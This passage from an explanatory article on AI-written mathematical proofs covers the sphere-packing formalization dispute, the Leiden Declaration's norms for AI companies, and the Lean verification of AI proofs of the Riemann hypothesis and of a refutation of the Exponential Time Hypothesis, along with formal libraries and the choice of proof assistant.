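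Hariharan had mixed feelings, but he was keen on the technology both before and after the shock of Han's email. In the last week of January, just before it arrived, he gave a talk at a workshop in Aarhus about his own experiments with AI-written proofs. In the history they wrote afterwards, he and the other maintainers called Gauss's result "nothing short of extraordinary". He told Scientific American, more wearily, that AI is disruptive and "that's how it is, I guess".

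Viazovska has said less about the dispute. The closest thing to a statement of her view is the paper she wrote with Hariharan, Poiroux and the others. It attributes the scepticism to different aims, since Gauss took a direct route to the theorem while the team wanted understanding and reusable code. It attributes the optimism to a hope that public collaboration will lead AI companies to consider such aims when they design their systems. It also calls the complete proof a unique achievement for both formal mathematics and machine learning.

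The tone is mild, as one would expect from a paper with authors on both sides. Viazovska also had ties to both, since she and Poiroux share research funding. Still, one of Gauss's developers put his name to a paper that says Gauss did not fully meet the project's objectives.

### What rules should AI companies follow?

The Leiden Declaration is the most prominent attempt so far to set norms. It grew out of a conference in September 2025, before the sphere-packing dispute, and it does not mention Math, Inc. A working group of 16, including Harris, published it on 2 June 2026 with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement. By late July it had more than 3,000 signatures.

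It asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of their colleagues. The sphere-packing project came earlier, so the company did not break any promise, but the comparison shows where practice already matched the declaration and where it didn't:

| What the declaration asks for | What happened with sphere packing |
|---|---|
| Credit for earlier human work | The joint announcement and paper credit the team |
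| Disclosure of tools and computing resources | The company named Gauss and described its three technical requests, but not the number of agents or the cost |
| Results that others can verify independently | The Lean code is public, but not the history of the run |
| Publication in peer-reviewed outlets, with press releases only as support | The announcement came in February, and a conference paper on dimension 8 followed |

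The declaration has no specific rule about finishing someone else's open project without telling them, which is what caused the dispute. Such a rule could be based on the team's own system for reserving tasks. A company could say which parts of a project it intends to attempt, share partial results as it gets them, and ask whether a student is relying on any of those parts. It would lose very little by doing this, except that its results would no longer come as a surprise.

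A company can also show off an AI system without finishing a project. The team planned a challenge for ItaLean and then postponed it. That challenge would have produced a fairer comparison than any company's announcement.

AI-written proofs also need a rule for maintenance. In September 2025 Kim Morrison wrote in Poiroux's thread that AI systems must be able to repair their proofs after each new version of Lean to take part in the wider community. Gauss upgraded the 8-dimensional proof to a new version once, but nobody has publicly committed to doing the later upgrades.

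Mathematicians who negotiate with a technology company usually have less money and legal support than it does. The declaration therefore recommends that professional organizations provide legal help and develop codes of practice. The sphere-packing team had some support of this kind from Avigad's institute, which its members thank in their paper for advice on AI policy.

Mathematicians were still debating whether to work with such companies at all when the International Congress of Mathematicians met in July. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the new Fields medallists, was about to leave for OpenAI. He told Scientific American that AI would soon be better than people at mathematical research, and that he hoped to prevent the worst version of that future from inside the company. Many of his colleagues saw the move as a betrayal, and some said giving him the medal had been a mistake.

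## Will proof assistants become the common language of mathematics?

Mathematicians need a language to certify that proofs are correct, to store results where others can find and use them, and to explain ideas to one another. Journal papers have long served all three purposes. Lean is already the usual way to certify the most important proofs that AI systems write. It is also a promising way to store mathematics, although large areas are missing. Mathematicians still do most of their explaining in ordinary prose.

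### Certifying proofs

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, have real part ½, except those at the negative even numbers. It implies a limit on how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. When Levent Alpöge released his and Claude's proof on 20 November 2026, the only usable version was in Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

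The next day, Lean users published a joint statement that the proof is correct, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had worked through four questions that Buzzard had posted on his blog, Xena, on 12 November, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement?
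- Could the proof depend on a bug in Lean?

The first question was easy because Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had checked. The others mostly required large computers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished compiling all 175,187 files before noon on the day of the release. By that evening, two independently written kernels had accepted the proof on his machines. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their running times as 28 minutes and just over three minutes.

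The faster kernel, con-leche, also addresses a worry that the sphere-packing review left open, that a bug in Lean's kernel could let it accept a false theorem. The reviewers mention no other kernel. In the following months, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Joachim Breitner responded by writing con-leche, which comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can never accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he counts 36 checkers for Lean. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

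A proof released on the same day shows how unusual this speed is. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. An expert had been studying it for months, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

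By 25 November, lsernau's public code repository *grh-lean* contained a much shorter Lean proof. The proof has 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million and about as many as Gauss's first complete proof in dimension 8. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who had already checked the long version, also checked the short one, as he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

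The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis took longer to check. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches meets a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that no algorithm can bring that exponent below some fixed fraction of n. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that does, with an exponent of at most a constant times

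n × (log log n)/√(log n).

The factor after n tends to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm, with (log log n)² instead of log log n, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). That still refutes the hypothesis, but it isn't the theorem in OpenAI's paper. Both companies' Lean proofs also count steps on a different model of a computer than their papers do. Carlos Toledo, an independent checker, pointed this out on the day of the release. On 6 November he reported computer checks that connect the two models, apart from some steps that are still in prose.

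This took 11 days, while the much longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis took one. The difference comes from stating the theorems. To state a theorem about algorithms, you have to define a computer and its running time, and people then have to compare those definitions with the usual ones.

A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't contain its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 papers in October, and Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't include a statement of the main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. But the three papers in that release since found to contain a sign error had no Lean code.

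Few mathematicians certify their own papers this way, but it is getting easier. Mitchell Taylor took about ten hours of classes on Lean and thinks he may have been the worst student in the class. In February 2026 a collaborator suggested using AI to formalize their work, and within a month they had formalized two joint papers in Lean. He writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that more than a dozen people in his research community have since done the same. He also uses Lean while writing. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six parts that must fit together at the end, and if Lean has checked one part, he can take more risks with the next.

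Aravind Asok of the University of Southern California doubts that formalizing mathematics is a good use of time. In Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026), he concedes that the literature contains many errors but calls mathematics "remarkably robust". Viazovska's paper supports his view. It contains sign errors, but experts rightly accepted the proof within weeks. Nobody can read 250,000 pages that way, so formal checking is the only realistic option for the longest AI proofs. For papers that people can read, much depends on how much work formalization takes. If formalizing a paper comes to take an afternoon, journals may well start to ask for it.

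### Storing and finding results

Math, Inc. wants to turn mathematics into a body of knowledge that people and machines can search and build on. In a formal library, every term has one definition and every theorem lists all its assumptions, so a computer can check whether a theorem applies to a given problem. Kontorovich compares using such a library to building a spaceship from parts that others have made and tested, without having to understand how they made them. Gauss could reuse the human team's definitions of packings and density in this way when formalizing the proof in dimension 24.

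In September, Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. launched a project to translate "all known math into formal code", as Hales reports, and asked people to imagine a trillion lines of it. That would be 400,000 times the size of Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines. Mathlib grew from about 260,000 theorems in March to nearly 300,000 in October. Taylor estimates that it covers most undergraduate mathematics, much of what graduate students learn, and some research topics.

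Beyond that, even stating a theorem can be hard. Buzzard gives two examples:

- The Hodge conjecture is one of the Millennium problems. A proposed Lean statement of it needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't have.
- The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom has formalized a proof in Lean, using an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 lines of that library define the terms in the theorem, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all of them carefully.

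For comparison, the definitions behind the sphere-packing theorem take up about a page.

Some basic facts are missing because nobody would think to write them down. Lance Fortnow describes one in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). If a test is fast, then a procedure that flips some bits of its input, runs it several times and reports whether any run succeeded is also fast. Fortnow had published a proof that relies on this fact without mentioning it, but proving the fact in Lean requires showing how a formally defined machine carries out every step. Before he posted his explanation of why such results are hard to formalize, OpenAI released a Lean proof of one of his examples, so he added a note that readers could perhaps ignore the whole post.

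AI systems can fill gaps in a library very quickly, but people may not want to use what they produce. Avigad, Buzzard and five other experts in formalization take sphere packing as their first example in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). They write that the human team soon found that cleaning up Gauss's code was more trouble than it was worth, and that it was better to throw the code away and start again, "still with ample help from AI". In February, the team had planned to edit the code and merge it in small pieces, so this outcome is much worse than it had hoped.

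They conclude that, apart from demonstrating the technology, the company's work "contributed nothing to mathematics". That is too harsh, because Gauss closed a gap that had held up the team for months and proved a theorem that Birkbeck wanted for Mathlib. But a library grows only if people use its contents, and there is no sign yet that they are using much of this work.

Their larger fear is that companies will spend millions of dollars on libraries that nobody uses, and so discourage people from building better ones. They would still like to see almost all of mathematics formalized. They imagine AI systems writing formal proofs as they work and discarding any reasoning that Lean rejects. To do this, the systems would need a library much larger than Mathlib and of similar quality.

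Taylor describes a more encouraging case from the theory of Banach lattices, a branch of analysis. David Muñoz-Lahoz had taught himself Lean by formalizing one of the field's main theorems, and in 2026 he began using AI to build a reusable library. Within two months it contained the core of the theory, and he was teaching colleagues how to contribute. He chose what to formalize based on what his field needed, whereas Gauss wrote its code to prove one theorem. If other fields find someone like him, formal libraries could become the main place to look up a theorem. That will take longer than writing the code, because someone has to decide on each field's definitions.

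### Explaining ideas

Maksym Radziwill, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that the real question in mathematics is "why?" and that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't answer it at all".

Viazovska's proof shows what he means. Once you see how a second difference removes the terms that grow too fast, you understand why she used E₂. Lean has to check that the terms cancel, but the check doesn't depend on the reason for trying this, which a reader of the code could easily miss.

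So far, people have explained the big AI proofs in prose. Within two days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler version, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommends starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described another simplification. Anthropic's own paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), is labeled "some parts" on a preprint site that labels papers by how well people understand them.

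For the Riemann hypothesis, Rubinstein is writing a guide with the help of three AI models. The second draft, dated two days after the announcement, has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions that are stated in the language of ordinary number theory and that the draft does not yet prove. An illustrated website, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the Lean code, so readers can turn to the code when the prose is unclear. The sphere-packing blueprint also links prose to code, but its prose was written first.

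People who formalize proofs often say that the work helps them understand the mathematics. In 2020 Peter Scholze was unsure about a long proof that he needed for a new theory. A team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz began formalizing it in Lean, and several months later they had confirmed it and found a cleaner proof. Buzzard (2022) argued in *What is the point of computers?* that proof assistants would also help mathematicians communicate and teach. Taylor thinks that writing a proof to Mathlib's standards gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem. But in these cases people learned by writing the code or guiding the work. When an AI system does the formalizing, nobody gets that benefit unless they study the result.

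A dominant language could also influence which mathematics people do. Quanta Magazine compares Lean to Bourbaki, a secret group of mostly French mathematicians who began rewriting mathematics in an abstract and rigorous style in the 1930s. Their style suited algebra and topology but not graph theory, which is more concrete and visual, and which many leading universities neglected for decades. Lean also suits number theory better than graph theory or category theory. Patrick Massot defends Bourbaki's abstraction because it forces you to find out "what really makes things work".

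Stephanie Dick of Simon Fraser University sees a subtler danger, which is that a formal system can draw people's attention away from the mathematical problem and towards the system's own behaviour. She has found many cases of this. In the sphere-packing project, for example, Hariharan chose right-angled paths to suit Mathlib, and the team then spent months on a difficulty that doesn't arise in Viazovska's paper. Part of the difficulty was mathematical, though, because the paper doesn't address the point where the function is undefined.

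In Silicon Reckoner's *Replies to my fan mail*, written in early 2022, Michael Harris has no quarrel with people who find formalization interesting or fun, but he objects to the belief that mathematicians are wrong to ignore it and will one day have to give in. He also points out that Scholze cares most about definitions and spent years finding the right form of one. For Harris, writing a definition is a creative act and accepting one is a social process, so mathematicians can't decide by logic which definitions a common library should contain.

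Harris expected formalization to stay marginal, but he has already turned out to be wrong about its use in certifying proofs. More plausibly, he compared compulsory formalization to the rule that authors submit papers in LaTeX, the standard typesetting system. Nearly every mathematician uses LaTeX, and it has little effect on the ideas in their papers. Lean could become just as common while mathematicians go on explaining their work in prose, at blackboards and in conversation.

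### Does the language have to be Lean?

Lean is one of several proof assistants that mathematicians use:

| Proof assistant | Logic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | Type theory | Sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24 |
| Rocq, called Coq until 2025 | A close relative of Lean's type theory | The four-colour theorem |
| Isabelle | Usually higher-order logic, which has simpler types | The list of graphs in the proof of the Kepler conjecture |
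| Agda | Type theory, including versions that treat equalities as paths | The calculation of π₃(S²) |

In principle, the choice of proof assistant makes little difference to most mathematics. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms. In practice, translation used to be slow and risky, which is why the Kepler team worried about the one statement it had to translate between systems by hand.

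AI makes it much easier to work in a less popular system. In January 2026 Josef Urban described how AI had formalized large parts of a topology textbook in a proof assistant based on set theory, writing 130,000 lines in two weeks. He predicted that formalization might become easy in any system that year.

Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University told Quanta Magazine in March that mathematicians should use more than one proof assistant, but she wasn't sure how practical this would be, given the work involved. By August, she and three colleagues had tested the idea by using OpenAI's Codex to formalize a well-known calculation in Agda (Carranza, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Autoformalizing the calculation of π₃(S²)*). The calculation shows that the maps from a 3-dimensional sphere to the surface of an ordinary ball fall into classes, one for every integer, where two maps belong to the same class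 if one can be continuously deformed into the other.

Their proof uses homotopy type theory, in which an equality between two points is a path from one to the other. On a circle, a point can equal itself in infinitely many ways, because a path from the point back to itself can go round any number of times in either direction. In Lean, any two proofs of the same equality count as identical, so all these paths would be the same. You can still do this topology in Lean by defining spaces and continuous paths in the traditional way, but even an AI that can write code for both systems can't translate the Agda proof line by line.

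For most theorems, Lean's advantage is what people have built around it. Lean users could certify the Riemann hypothesis in a day because Mathlib already had a trusted statement and several independent checkers were available. A proof in Agda or Isabelle would need its own versions of both. Gauss benefited in the same way from the human team's Lean code. If AI translation becomes reliable, a team could work in whichever system suits its subject and translate the finished theorem into Lean. Someone would still have to check that the statement means the same thing in both systems.
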